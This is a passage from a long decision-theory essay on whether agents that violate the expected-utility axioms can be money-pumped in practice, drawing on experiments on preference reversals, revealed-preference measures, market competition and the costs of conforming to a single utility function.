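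Armstrong draws a similar limit in *In conclusion* (2009). He thinks people should maximise expected utility in nearly all their decisions, but need not do so for a single extreme event that nobody can use for a money pump and that other gambles can't average out. His examples include a rogue AI that threatens humanity and Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an astronomically large reward that he almost certainly won't deliver. An agent that met the mugger often enough would have to go by expected utility, but one that meets him only once may refuse.

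For such cases, Armstrong favours a rule that penalises very large standard deviations. Some rules of this kind would make an agent turn down a gift that can't leave it worse off. For example, an agent that values a lottery at its mean minus half its standard deviation would refuse a free 10% chance of $100, because it values that chance at 10 − 15 = −5. The example agent avoids this problem because it never values a lottery below its worst outcome.

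Thoma thinks that if a theory gives almost the same advice as expected utility theory about small gambles, it isn't a real alternative. Wilkinson replies that a theory most needs to get rare, momentous choices right, such as a political leader's decision whether to start a war. Wilkinson's point matters more for an agent deciding how to act. No matter how many small gambles the agent has judged by their expected utility, that doesn't show it should judge a momentous one the same way.

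They don't show that it should be cautious, either. The agent's attitude to risk has to be defensible on other grounds, and so does a maximiser's indifference to spread on its own utility scale. There may also be practical reasons to distrust a long shot. *On expected utility, part 2* argues that it can be reasonable to take gambles that one will predictably lose. In a discussion of the essay, a reader compared saving one life almost for certain with a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The reader would be inclined to save the one in a real emergency, mainly because they would doubt that the chance was really 1%. The long shot looked much better to them when they imagined being sure of the figure.

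## How much exploitation do real agents face?

Armstrong warned in *Money pumping* that alternatives to expected utility theory are "bad for your wealth". How bad they are depends on how often someone is able and willing to make the right series of offers. Most of the evidence is indirect and comes from experiments on inconsistent choices, measures of waste in people's purchases, and economic theory about how competition affects exploiters.

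### What an exploiter needs

A money pump works in practice only if the exploiter has several advantages at once:

- He knows the agent's preferences, including roughly how much it will pay for each swap.
- He controls the order of the offers, so that nobody interrupts the series with a different one.
- The agent regards what it gets back at the end as the same thing it gave up.
- Trading costs him less than the agent will pay.
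- No rival makes the agent a better offer.

Many pumps would cost the exploiter more to run than they earn. He has to serve the coffee drinker three cups to earn a penny from her. The independence pump can earn more, but the exploiter has to write a contract, wait for the draw and come back with a second offer.

The exploiter also runs a risk unless he can be sure that the agent will make the second trade. Suppose the example agent buys the contract that replaces the gamble with $1 million if E occurs, and then decides to keep the million. The exploiter has paid out $1 million and is left with the gamble. He will probably make a large profit, but from the start there was a 1% chance that E would occur and the gamble would then pay nothing.

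It is hard to tell from outside whether an agent has come back to where it started. The essay *On Money-Pump Arguments* describes someone who keeps paying to move around the same few cities. They are paying to go in circles if they care only about which city they are in, but not if they value the journeys. A participant in the online discussion *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* adds that an agent with well-ordered values may pay for benefits that an observer can't easily see, so its trades would look exactly like a money pump. One way to tell the difference is to offer the whole series of trades as a package. Someone who values the journeys would buy the round trip, but someone who cares only about which city they are in would pay nothing to end up where they started.

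The essay also discusses how powerful the exploiter has to be. An exploiter who could control how the agent interprets each offer could exploit it. But he could do the same to an expected-utility maximiser, so this kind of exploitation is no reason to obey the axioms.

Even an exploiter with every advantage may be unable to make money from an agent that violates the axioms. In *On money pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) formally define invulnerability to money pumps and a requirement of "maximal opportunism", which is roughly that the agent takes the gains open to it. They show that behaviour can meet both standards without satisfying any of the usual consistency assumptions. Two further conditions must be combined with maximal opportunism to restore a consistent ordering and the sure-thing principle. So an experiment that finds people violating the axioms doesn't by itself show that anyone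 could make money from them.

### Why walking away from one trader isn't enough

*Against Dutch Book Arguments* (2016) suggests that an agent with intransitive preferences could also protect itself by no longer trading in a good once it realises it is being exploited. Like Armstrong's unlosing agent, it would keep its circular preferences but never complete a cycle of trades.

For the coffee drinker, the rule has to be about the cups she has held, not the traders she deals with. Suppose she stops dealing with anyone who has taken her round the cycle twice. Each trader then gets only two pennies, but 500 traders get $10 between them. Traders could also divide up the cycle. One could offer her three lumps in exchange for a cup with one, another could offer two lumps for the cup with three, and a third could offer one lump for the cup with two. No single trader would take her round the cycle,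 so her rule would never exclude any of them. The first two needn't know about the third. She is safe only if she remembers which cups she has had and refuses to pay for one she gave up.

Exploitation is harder to notice for an agent that violates independence. An insurer might charge it to remove a risk in the spring, and a stockbroker might charge it to take the risk back in the autumn. The next pair of trades would involve a different risk, so the agent would have to recognise the pattern without seeing the same goods twice. It could track whether it is losing money overall, but an agent that takes risks can also lose money through bad luck, and it may take many trades to tell bad luck from exploitation.

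Competition among many traders also helps the agent. If one trader earns a penny on the last swap, another can offer the same swap for half a penny.

### People who put a higher price on the bet they turned down

The best-known laboratory evidence of exploitable preferences comes from *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, by the psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971). Subjects saw pairs of bets with nearly the same average payoff. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Subjects first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and put a price on each.

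Many subjects chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. The opposite reversal was much rarer. The table gives each kind of reversal as a share of all the pairs of bets subjects judged.

| Experiment | Chose the safer bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| 173 subjects, imaginary bets, selling prices | 42.5% | 3.1% |
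| 66 subjects, imaginary bets, buying prices | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| 14 subjects, real bets, selling prices | 32.1% | 4.8% |

Random mistakes would not produce such a lopsided pattern. Subjects in the first experiment rated their preferences as just as strong when they reversed them as when they didn't, so they weren't indifferent. In the third experiment, subjects gave every answer three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the third, and then played the bets for up to $8.

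Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. When they choose between two bets, they have no such starting point. The second experiment supports this. Across its 49 pairs, the size of the possible win affected only prices, and the size of the possible loss affected only choices. An exploiter could therefore look for pairs in which the long shot offers both a much larger win and a much larger loss. For one such pair, 40 of the 66 subjects reversed.

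In the pump, the exploiter starts with both bets. He sells the subject the long shot at the subject's own price, and takes it back in exchange for the safer bet, which the subject prefers. He then buys back the safer bet at the subject's price for it, which is lower. He has both bets again and keeps the difference between the prices.

In the first experiment, subjects' selling prices for long shots averaged $3.56 above the bets' average payoff, and their selling prices for safer bets averaged 7 cents below it. At those prices, the exploiter would make about $3.60 a round on the pair described above. But in the pump the subject has to buy the long shot, and people generally demand more to sell a bet than they would pay for it. In the second experiment, buying prices for long shots averaged 4 cents below the average payoff. If a subject bought the long shot at about that price and sold the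 safer bet at the first experiment's selling price, the exploiter would make about 2 cents a round.

This comparison is rough because the experiments used different participants and bets, and some participants would no doubt have paid much more than the average. But it suggests that preference reversals are easier to find than to exploit. It also gives some practical reason to take seriously a doubt in *On Money-Pump Arguments* about how a decision tree represents what the agent starts with. Formally, it makes no difference whether someone owns a bet and can give it up or lacks it and can acquire it, but people price the two differently.

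Lichtenstein and Slovic described the money pump to some of their subjects but didn't run it. After the third experiment, they interviewed the 11 subjects who had shown the predicted reversal and tried to talk them out of it. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing how the pump worked, and two refused to change any. One subject conceded that he was using two different models but thought that "in terms of just betting, they're sound enough".

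Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that decision-making shortcuts may save effort and lead to results not much worse than the best ones. People who use these shortcuts assume that the world, unlike the experiment, isn't set up to exploit them.

Casino gamblers show these reversals too. In a follow-up study, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972) tested patrons of a Las Vegas casino. Like the students, the patrons used different strategies for choosing and for pricing, and they showed reversals for unfavourable bets as well as favourable ones. A casino can profit from such customers without a money pump, because its games already pay out less than they take in.

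### Do the inconsistencies fade?

Some experiments suggest that an exploiter would have only a short time to profit before people learned from their losses. Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, reported that reversals subside in these settings. Repeated auctions with immediate feedback have a similar effect. Reversals appear in the first round, but after five rounds people's bids mostly agree with their choices. Pricing bets repeatedly outside an auction reduces reversals less.

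People can become more consistent even without feedback. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, gave 308 subjects in Britain and Germany 15 menus, each with two to four money lotteries. Subjects went through the menus five times without feedback, and could put off a choice at a small expected cost. In the last round, 57.5% of subjects made choices that fitted some consistent ranking of the lotteries, and 40% made choices that fitted expected utility. Both figures were nearly twice as high as in the first round.

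17.5% of the subjects had a consistent ranking that no expected-utility maximiser would have. The example agent belongs in this group, which is safe from strong pumps but not from weak ones. For another 42.5%, no strict ranking fitted all 15 choices. Some of these people may have been indifferent between lotteries or made a mistake, so the figure doesn't measure how many an exploiter could pump.

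Many subjects in the experiment also moved towards expected utility although nobody had threatened to exploit them. Those who learned scored higher on tests of cognitive ability than those who didn't, which suggests that at least some of the original violations were mistakes rather than considered attitudes to risk. But the choices of 60% of subjects still didn't fit expected utility at the end, and the rest had conformed only on 15 menus built from seven lotteries.

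How much a person with unusual preferences can lose also depends on what they do when tempted to drop a plan. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, retells Hammond's example of someone who would most like to take an addictive drug for a while and then stop, but will want to continue once they have started. A naive person becomes an addict, a sophisticated one never starts, and a resolute one starts and then stops.

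The three types are not easy to tell apart by their choices, because naive and resolute people make the same first choice, and someone who stops may never have felt tempted to continue. Experimenters therefore have to find out what people want at the later point separately from what they do there. People were seldom resolute in the early experiments that Etchart-Vincent reviewed. That result favors exploiters, who can take the most from naive agents and nothing from resolute ones.

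### Measuring pumpable money in purchases

Economists have also worked out how to measure exploitability from shopping records. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, begin with a consumer who buys two goods in two periods:

| Period | Prices of the two goods | Quantities bought | Cost | Cost of the other period's purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 and $2 | 1 and 2 | $5 | $4 |
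| 2 | $2 and $1 | 2 and 1 | $5 | $4 |

In each period, the consumer buys more of whichever good is more expensive. An arbitrageur could sell the consumer both bundles for a total of $10 and buy each bundle in the period when it costs $4. He would make $2 and end with the same stock of goods he started with.

For longer records, Lanier and colleagues define the total money pump as the largest profit obtainable by matching the consumer's purchases to different dates. They prove that it equals the smallest amount the consumer can have overspent, whichever well-behaved utility function they have, assuming their total utility is the sum of the utilities of their purchases.

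Over a long period, an arbitrageur who knows only how often each set of prices and each set of purchases occurs does as well on average as one who foresees every price and purchase. But he still has to buy the goods from the shop, store them and resell them to the consumer. The measure also counts any money that the consumer could have saved by buying the same things on different dates, whether or not anyone could collect it.

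A positive figure can also come from ordinary preferences that change over time. Suppose someone buys one coffee at $2 one week and two at $3 each the next, when they are working long shifts. They have spent $8, and an arbitrageur who bought two at $2 and one at $3 would have spent $7 on the same three coffees. This counts as a money pump of $1, although the person simply wanted more coffee in the second week. The figure is zero only if the purchases fit a single unchanging utility function and a constant value of money.

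An earlier measure, which Federico Echenique and colleagues proposed in 2011, counts only purchases that contradict each other, as in the table, where the consumer turned down each bundle when it was the cheaper one. The coffee purchases wouldn't count, because whenever the person turned down two coffees, the coffees cost more than what the person bought. The measure also averages the profit over the possible trading cycles instead of adding up everything an arbitrageur could extract, so it gives a lower figure.

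### What competition does to an exploiter

Competition between sellers can protect consumers from exploitation. In *Safety in Markets*, Laibson and Yariv (2007) studied an economy whose consumers may have any beliefs about their own future behaviour and almost any preferences about consumption over time, provided those preferences are separable between periods. They proved that in competitive equilibrium no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves them with strictly less than they started with. A monopolist could exploit some of the same consumers.

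For example, suppose someone buys a $100 bond in the morning because they want to save, then sells it in the evening because they now want to spend. A single dealer might charge them $105 and buy the bond back for $95. If many dealers compete and there is no news during the day, they can buy and sell at $100 and lose no money by changing their mind.

Trading costs weaken this protection. *Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson 2004), an earlier version of the paper, concluded that when trading is costly, a series of trades that loses money is plausible only if people have wrong beliefs about their own future behaviour. If each trade in the bond costs a dollar in commission, the saver ends the day $2 poorer, even though no dealer has made an unusual profit. A saver who foresaw the evening's change of mind wouldn't have bought the bond.

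The theorem is about choices over time, whereas the example agent's problem is its attitude to risk. Rival traders would still help it, because the pump works only if nobody else wants the gamble. Suppose these traders will pay up to the gamble's average winnings, about $4.5 million, if E occurs. They will then outbid an exploiter who offers only $1 million and also wants a fee. At the competitive price, the agent gets about $4.5 million if E occurs and $1 million if it doesn't. If its utility rises steadily between $1 million and $5 million, it values the $4.5 million at about 1.89 and the gamble at only 1.65, so it doesn't want to buy the gamble back.

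Non-standard preferences can still do harm in a competitive market. Laibson and Yariv point out that they lead to different outcomes in equilibrium, even though consumers with standard and non-standard preferences are both safe from series of trades that would leave them worse off overall. A person who abandons one savings plan after another may reach old age with very little, without ever making trades that an exploiter could have profited from.

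### Does arbitrage make an agent neutral about risk?

Markets can also change how an agent chooses by giving it a price for each risk. According to *Weird Things About Money*, Armstrong summarised the money-pump arguments for applying the VNM axioms directly to money, which would make an agent value a gamble at its average cash payoff. The axioms themselves do not require this risk neutrality.

Suppose one ticket pays $200 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $200 if the same coin lands tails. Together they are worth exactly $200, so if both trade freely and nothing else distinguishes heads from tails, each must cost $100. If an agent that dislikes risk sells its heads ticket for $90, the buyer can make a $10 arbitrage profit by reselling it for $100.

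However, the agent can avoid this loss without valuing the ticket at $100, as long as it knows the market price and refuses to sell for less. Suppose the example agent's utility is again measured in dollars, so that it values the ticket at 0.25 × $200 = $50. If it is offered the ticket or $95 in cash, it should take the ticket, sell it for $100 and keep the money. A risk-neutral maximiser would also choose the ticket, but the agent still dislikes risk, which is why it ends up holding cash.

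The same strategy works for any set of options that the agent can sell immediately for a known price, and the money is worth having whatever the agent's attitude to risk. In such choices the agent acts as if it obeyed the axioms, with money standing in for utility, but its reason for doing so has nothing to do with independence. A risk-averse expected-utility maximiser would do the same.

Prices don't always match average payoffs, though. In a farming region where everyone suffers in a drought, a ticket that pays in a drought will cost more than its average payoff, because most people want one and few can afford to sell. Traders can't cancel this risk by pairing it with its opposite, as they can with bets on a coin toss. They can spread some risks across regions or over many years, but only if the bad years don't coincide and they can estimate the probabilities. An agent that goes by market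 prices will then still maximise a weighted sum, but its weights will come from those prices, so it will give a drought more weight than its true probability.

The strategy also requires low trading costs and a buyer. Nobody can sell the risk of a serious illness the way they can sell a bet on a coin flip, and very large or unusual gambles may have no market.

### Do markets drive out other kinds of agent?

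Even if nobody uses a money pump against them, agents that violate the axioms might gradually lose wealth to agents that don't, until they hardly affect prices. Whether this happens depends on which expected-utility maximisers they compete with.

Three agents start with $100 each and can choose a new stake each round in the earlier investment, which multiplies the stake by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The table shows how much each agent has after 100 rounds if the stake is multiplied by 1.5 in exactly half of them.

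| Agent | Share of wealth it stakes | Wealth after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The example agent, with utility in dollars, judging each round alone | None | $100 |
| A maximiser of expected wealth | All | About 52 cents |
| A maximiser of expected log wealth | A quarter | About $186 |

Two of these agents maximise expected utility, and one of those two does far worse than the agent that doesn't. Selection by wealth favours agents that stake about a quarter of their wealth, whatever their reason for doing so. An agent that doesn't maximise expected utility, but whose preferences led it to stake a quarter, would do as well as the one that maximises expected log wealth.

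The result also depends on whether all agents face the same luck. If one coin decides every agent's return, the maximisers of expected wealth almost certainly all lose nearly everything. If each agent has its own coin and there are enough agents, a lucky few become so rich that the group's average wealth reaches about $13,000. These few could own most of the wealth in the market, while nearly all the others are ruined.

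A market may itself also be a counterexample. In *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, an essay on what kinds of mind might be stable, Anna Salamon suggests that economies violate independence yet get better at bringing about results over time. She credits the idea to Garrabrant.

An economy has no fixed utility function, because its members want different things and their influence depends on their wealth. Suppose Ann wants her town to have a theatre and has $100 to spend on it, while Ben wants a stadium and has $90. Ann outbids Ben, so the town gets a theatre. Now suppose there is a chance of a flood, which Ann fears and Ben doesn't. She spends $30 on protection that helps only if the flood comes. If it doesn't come, she has $70 left, Ben outbids her, and the town gets a stadium. The possibility of a flood has changed what the town chooses when no flood comes, which violates the independence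 axiom.

Ann got the protection she paid for, so nobody has cheated anyone. She and Ben may both be expected-utility maximisers. As with Rabinowicz's married couple, the violation appears only when we treat the group as a single agent. The example is therefore limited evidence about an individual, who can't explain a change of mind by saying that somebody else now has more money.

Salamon calls economies a "maybe-example". She doesn't know of any mathematical account of how an economy could protect itself against invading armies, thieves or people who manipulate its central bank, but she doesn't know of one for expected-utility maximisers either. They too would have to stop new goals from taking over parts of them, and the VNM theorem doesn't explain how they could.

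## What does conforming cost, and which utility function should the agent follow?

An agent that violates the VNM axioms can protect itself from money pumps by always following a single utility function, but it then has to override some of its own preferences. Suppose the agent can compare any two lotteries. By the VNM theorem, if some utility function ranked every pair of lotteries as the agent does, the agent would satisfy the axioms. Since it violates at least one axiom, any utility function it follows must rank at least one pair differently.

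The coffee drinker prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. Of the six ways to rank the cups, three reverse one of her preferences and three reverse two. If she treats all the cups as equally good, she overrides all three preferences. Which ranking loses her the least depends on how strong each preference is and how often it matters. Suppose she would pay a penny for one lump instead of two, a penny for two instead of three, and five pennies for three instead of one. She should then reverse one of the penny preferences, unless both of those choices come up more than five times as often as the choice between three lumps and one.

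An agent can give up less when it conforms by filling gaps in its preferences. For example, an agent with no exact exchange rate between apples and oranges can pick one from the range it finds acceptable without reversing any strict preference. It gives up only the freedom to choose either option later.

### Choosing a stand-in for the example agent

An expected-utility maximizer choosing for the example agent has to value $5 million at some multiple of $1 million. If the multiple is above 1.1, it chooses a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing over a sure $1 million, although the agent values the gamble 0.0099 less. If the multiple is below 1.1, it chooses an 11% chance of $1 million over a 10% chance of $5 million, although the agent values the 11% chance 0.0079 less.

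Suppose a share q of the agent's choices are of the first kind and the rest are of the second. The average loss per choice is 0.0099q with the higher ratio and 0.0079(1 − q) with the lower one, so the higher ratio gives the smaller loss when q is below about 0.44.

Other choices can matter much more than these two. The table adds a choice between $1 million for certain and a 60% chance of $5 million. The agent values the certain $1 million at 1 and the gamble at 0.72, so it prefers the certain $1 million.

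| Ratio of u($5m) to u($1m) | Cost in the first Allais choice | Cost in the second Allais choice | Cost in the new choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0 | 0.0079 | 0 |
| √2 | 0.0099 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (the agent's own u) | 0.0099 | 0 | 0.28 |

The agent's own utility function does worst here. A ratio of √2 matches the agent's preferences whenever each lottery offers a single prize, so it leads to mistakes only when a lottery offers more than one.

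These sums are only an illustration, because the agent can't add values across choices under its own theory. Suppose it faces the first Allais choice twice, with independent draws, and the utilities of its prizes add up. If we add the losses from each choice, taking both gambles is 0.0198 worse than taking $1 million twice. But if the agent values the two gambles together, they are only about 0.0002 worse. Three gambles valued together are worth about 3.02, which is better than getting $1 million for sure three times.

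The ranking of the stand-ins can therefore change when the agent considers many independent choices together. If it faces the new choice 100 times, always taking the 60% chance is worth about 114, compared with 100 for always taking the million. The agent now does better by following its own u than by following √2. So it needs to know how many choices it will face and how they are related before it can pick a stand-in.

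### Is conforming cheaper than being exploited?

Conforming is justified only if it prevents an expected loss larger than what the agent gives up by conforming. That expected loss is the probability of exploitation multiplied by the amount the agent would lose. Conforming can therefore be unjustified even when an exploiter is present.

Suppose the agent has $1 million for certain. Unless it pays an exploiter 0.005, he will offer it the gamble if E occurs. A sophisticated agent pays and keeps 0.995. With a ratio above 1.1, the agent refuses to pay and then accepts the gamble, which leaves it with only 0.9901 by its own preferences. It avoids exploitation but would have done better to pay. With a ratio below 1.1, the agent refuses both offers and keeps the whole million, which is the best result.

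A naive agent can lose more. When it buys the contract that replaces the gamble with $1 million and then buys the gamble back, fees of 0.005 and 0.1 reduce the value of its position by about 0.008. A ratio above 1.1 prevents this, but the agent then loses 0.0099 every time it faces a genuine choice between the sure million and the gamble.

If we again add values across choices, conforming leaves the agent better off only if it meets this exploiter more than about five times for every four honest choices. If he charged the highest fees the agent would accept, the loss would be about 0.029, and the threshold would fall to about one meeting for every three honest choices. Judging by the evidence on real money pumps, exploiters are much rarer than that.

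### Narrower remedies

The agent may be able to protect itself without changing how it makes its other choices. A binding contract to keep the million is worth having if it costs less than the exploiter's fee, but the agent has to foresee the threat and sign before E occurs.

The agent could also refuse any trade that someone might later offer to reverse. It would then never buy the exploiter's contract, but it would also turn down useful insurance whenever someone might offer to take the policy back. The rule doesn't help against a threatened offer, because in that case the agent pays before any trade.

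An agent that conforms only with strangers, on the grounds that friends have less reason to exploit it, creates a new weakness by using two standards. Suppose it follows its own preferences with friends and a stand-in with a ratio of 2 with strangers. A friend who means no harm sells it the contract that replaces the gamble with $1 million. If E occurs, a stranger offers to sell the gamble back. The stand-in assigns 1.82 to the gamble and 1 to the million, so the agent pays a second time and ends up where it started.

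An agent using a stand-in with a ratio below 1.1 would refuse the stranger's offer, but that stand-in fails when the agent gets nothing if E doesn't occur. A stranger can then trade the agent an 11% chance of $1 million for its 10% chance of $5 million, and if E occurs, a friend can sell the gamble back to the agent. To be safe, the agent would have to use the same stand-in for all related trades, and it may not know in advance which trades are related.

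### The cost of working out consistent values

An agent must first construct its stand-in utility function, which takes n − 2 indifference probabilities for n outcomes, such as the traveller's 3/4 for Bangkok. The agent's answers to different questions may also imply conflicting utilities. The example agent is indifferent between $1 million for certain and a 70.7% chance of $5 million. If $0 has utility 0, this implies that $5 million has √2 times the utility of $1 million. Its refusal of the 89/10/1 gamble implies a ratio below 1.1.

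To conform, an agent with cyclic preferences has to find a ranking of its options that reverses as little as possible of what it cares about, and even ten options have 3,628,800 possible rankings.

Armstrong's post *Closest stable alternative preferences* discusses how agents with limited abilities might deal with this. An ideal agent could remember all its past choices or choose a policy for every possible situation, but a limited agent can do neither. It might choose a roughly right policy, or keep a record of its decisions and replace that record with a compatible utility function when it gets too long to consult. Armstrong expects limits on memory, computing power and foresight to lead to different stable preferences.

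Armstrong adds that an agent that nearly maximises the expectation of u might end up maximising that of a different function. The example agent shows how this could happen, since √2 fits its choices between single prizes better than its own u does. He therefore suggests asking which stable preferences an agent would converge to, and whether they would keep the original preferences' advantages, such as resistance to Pascal's mugging.

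How much effort an agent should put into conforming depends on how many related decisions it makes. According to Armstrong, an agent is under no pressure to become an expected-utility maximiser if it makes a single decision, but under a lot of pressure if it makes trillions of related ones. A reader pointed out that an agent may be unable to tell whether an attempt to modify itself will succeed, so it risks ending up with preferences it didn't intend.

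### When does it make little difference?

An agent that nearly satisfies the axioms may lose little by conforming, and conforming may distort its preferences only slightly. Chambers and Echenique make this precise for agents whose preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. For each lottery, they find the probability α that makes the agent indifferent between the lottery and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability α and the worst outcome otherwise. For an expected-utility maximiser, the α of a mixture of two lotteries is the average of their αs, weighted by the probabilities in the mixture.

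Suppose the agent's α for every mixture is within ε of that average. Chambers and Echenique prove that some expected-utility function matches the agent's value for every sure outcome and differs from the agent's value for any lottery with k possible outcomes by less than (k − 1)ε. Both scales run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best.

For the example agent, the utility function that agrees with it about sure outcomes has a ratio of √2. Over lotteries with these three outcomes, the function's values differ from the agent's by at most about 0.064. By following the function, the agent therefore loses at most a 6.4-percentage-point chance of $5 million in any one choice. In the first Allais choice, it loses only about a third of a percentage point.

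Whether 6.4 percentage points is a small loss depends on the prizes. A 6.4% chance of $5 million is worth $320,000 on average. If the prizes were $1 and $5 and their utilities had the same ratio, the same chance of $5 would be worth 32 cents.

Chambers and Echenique also show that a small change in a probability can remove an apparent violation. Many people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. With standard estimates of how people weight probabilities, the conflict disappears if we raise the 25% chance to 27%. For the example agent's Allais choices, we would have to raise the 11% chance of $1 million to a little over 14%.

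Such a repair covers only the lotteries in the example, and general guarantees can be weak. When Chambers and Echenique relax the independence axiom itself by ε, their bound is n²ε for n possible prizes. With seven prizes and an ε of 0.02, the bound is 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it guarantees almost nothing.

When probabilities are unknown, the gap between an agent's valuations and its stand-in's can grow with the stakes. Consider an agent that values each bet by the least favourable mix of colours in the urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. It values any bet on black at zero, since there may be no black balls. A stand-in that assigns black a probability of 1/3 values a $1 bet at 33 cents and a $1 million bet at about $333,000. Chambers and Echenique show that no single bound on the gap holds for such an agent at all stakes. A bound exists for some agents whose ambiguity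 aversion fades as the stakes rise.

### Could the agent obey the axioms by redescribing outcomes?

Perhaps the agent doesn't need to override its preferences, because they satisfy the axioms once we describe the outcomes fully. This is most plausible when the agent cares about fairness. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, suggest that people can value chances for their own sake, and that a half-chance of a good can be worth more than half as much as the good. This would explain why the mother in Machina's example prefers tossing a coin for a gift to giving it to either child outright.

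In one of their examples, a decision maker can give a good to R or toss a coin between B and G. The toss makes the good slightly less valuable to whoever gets it. She prefers the fairer option, but once the coin has landed, it seems better to give the good to R and avoid the reduction. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that the toss benefited B and G by giving each a chance, and that giving the good to R would take this benefit away, so she has a reason to keep to her plan. She shouldn't toss again either, because if B won the first toss, a second would give G an overall chance of three-quarters.

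As with the mother, recording these chances in the outcomes makes her preferences fit the axioms, at least formally. Otherwise she violates separability.

Bradley and Stefánsson don't think risk works the same way. Someone who wants to eliminate risk can still do so after E occurs by taking the million, whatever they would have received if E hadn't occurred. Such a person would plan to take it even if they would get nothing when E doesn't occur, although in a single draw they prefer the 10% chance of $5 million to the 11% chance of $1 million. They violate reduction but not separability. The example agent has the same Allais preferences but wants the gamble after E occurs, so a redescription that fits one may not fit the other.

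In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz proposes including risk in the description of the outcome, so that losing could become "nothing, having taken an avoidable risk". Frustration at losing can't explain every case of risk aversion, because someone might dislike risk even if the draw took place after their death and their children never learned how they had received the money.

For the example agent, we could subtract a risk penalty from the utility of every outcome in a lottery. If the penalty is 0.0999 for the 89/10/1 gamble, 0.18 for the 10% chance of $5 million and 0.0979 for the 11% chance of $1 million, the resulting expected utilities equal the agent's own values. We can find the penalty for any lottery by subtracting the agent's value from the original expected utility. The agent then counts as an expected-utility maximiser, but it makes the same choices as before and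 pays the same exploiters.

### Does redescription empty the axioms?

This method would work for any agent that assigns values to lotteries, which is why many theorists distrust it. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) quotes the decision theorist Howard Raiffa's complaint that "no longer is zero the same as zero".

Philosophers have proposed several tests for when two outcomes count as different: whether it would be rational to prefer one to the other, whether the agent actually does, or whether they differ in a property the agent cares about. Baccelli and Mongin favour the test based on the agent's actual preferences, but point out that these can be hard to discover. Someone with Allais preferences may say they fear regret without being able to say which outcomes it affects.

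Baccelli and Mongin also object that redescriptions are often incomplete. In the first Allais choice, someone who gambles and gets nothing will regret not taking the sure $1 million, but someone who takes the million will also have regrets if the gamble would have paid $5 million. Minimising the largest possible regret doesn't explain the Allais pattern, because the agent compares the same regrets in both choices and so picks the safer option both times or the riskier one both times.

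Redescribing outcomes to include disappointment works better, because disappointment depends on how what the agent gets compares with what it could have expected. The 89/10/1 gamble pays $1.39 million on average, while the 10% chance of $5 million pays $500,000 on average, so getting nothing is more disappointing in the 89/10/1 gamble. A cautious enough agent will then show the Allais pattern. But the disappointment in one case depends on what would have happened in others, so the theory violates the sure-thing principle that the redescription was meant to preserve.

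Schwarz is less worried about emptiness. Many scientific theories make no predictions without further assumptions, and we often have independent evidence about what people want. For example, we can safely assume that players in a world chess tournament want to win. In a blog post, he says he would try to keep the simple rule of maximising expected utility and put constraints on the utility function instead. He notes that Richard Pettigrew has restated Buchak's theory in this way. He also cites *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* (2020), in which Mongin and Baccelli say they think this approach would be "utterly unpractical" for theories of regret.

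However, Schwarz also acknowledges that describing outcomes in enough detail may make it impossible to measure the utilities that the agent is supposed to follow. Suppose Machina's mother cares whether she chooses who gets the gift or leaves it to chance. To measure her utilities in von Neumann's way, we would have to ask her about a lottery whose prizes include "Abigail gets the gift, and not by lottery". No such lottery is possible, so we can't expect her to have a preference about it. Some other methods avoid this problem by using preferences between propositions instead of lotteries.

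### Is paying to avoid risk a loss?

If avoiding risk is one of the agent's aims, a fee that removes a risk may be the price of a service. But if someone offered the example agent a package in which it buys the contract and then buys the gamble back, it would refuse. The two trades together are therefore a loss even if we respect its attitude to risk.

The package test is less helpful when an exploiter threatens to make an offer, because a sophisticated agent knowingly pays to prevent it. But the exploiter is selling protection from something he would otherwise do himself. If someone else were going to make the offer, a person who could block it would be providing a real service.

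The timing of a choice raises the same question. Bradley and Stefánsson's risk-averse person would rather choose between the million and the gamble after E has occurred than before the draw. Someone could charge them a fee to wait, even though they would then take the million, which they could have chosen for free at the start. They have wasted the fee if they care only about money, but not if they also value choosing when they can be certain of the result.

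When the service is real, an agent that conforms may have to do without it. By its own preferences, the example agent would pay 0.005 for a binding contract that replaced the gamble with $1 million, but it would refuse if it conformed using a stand-in ratio of √2 or 2.
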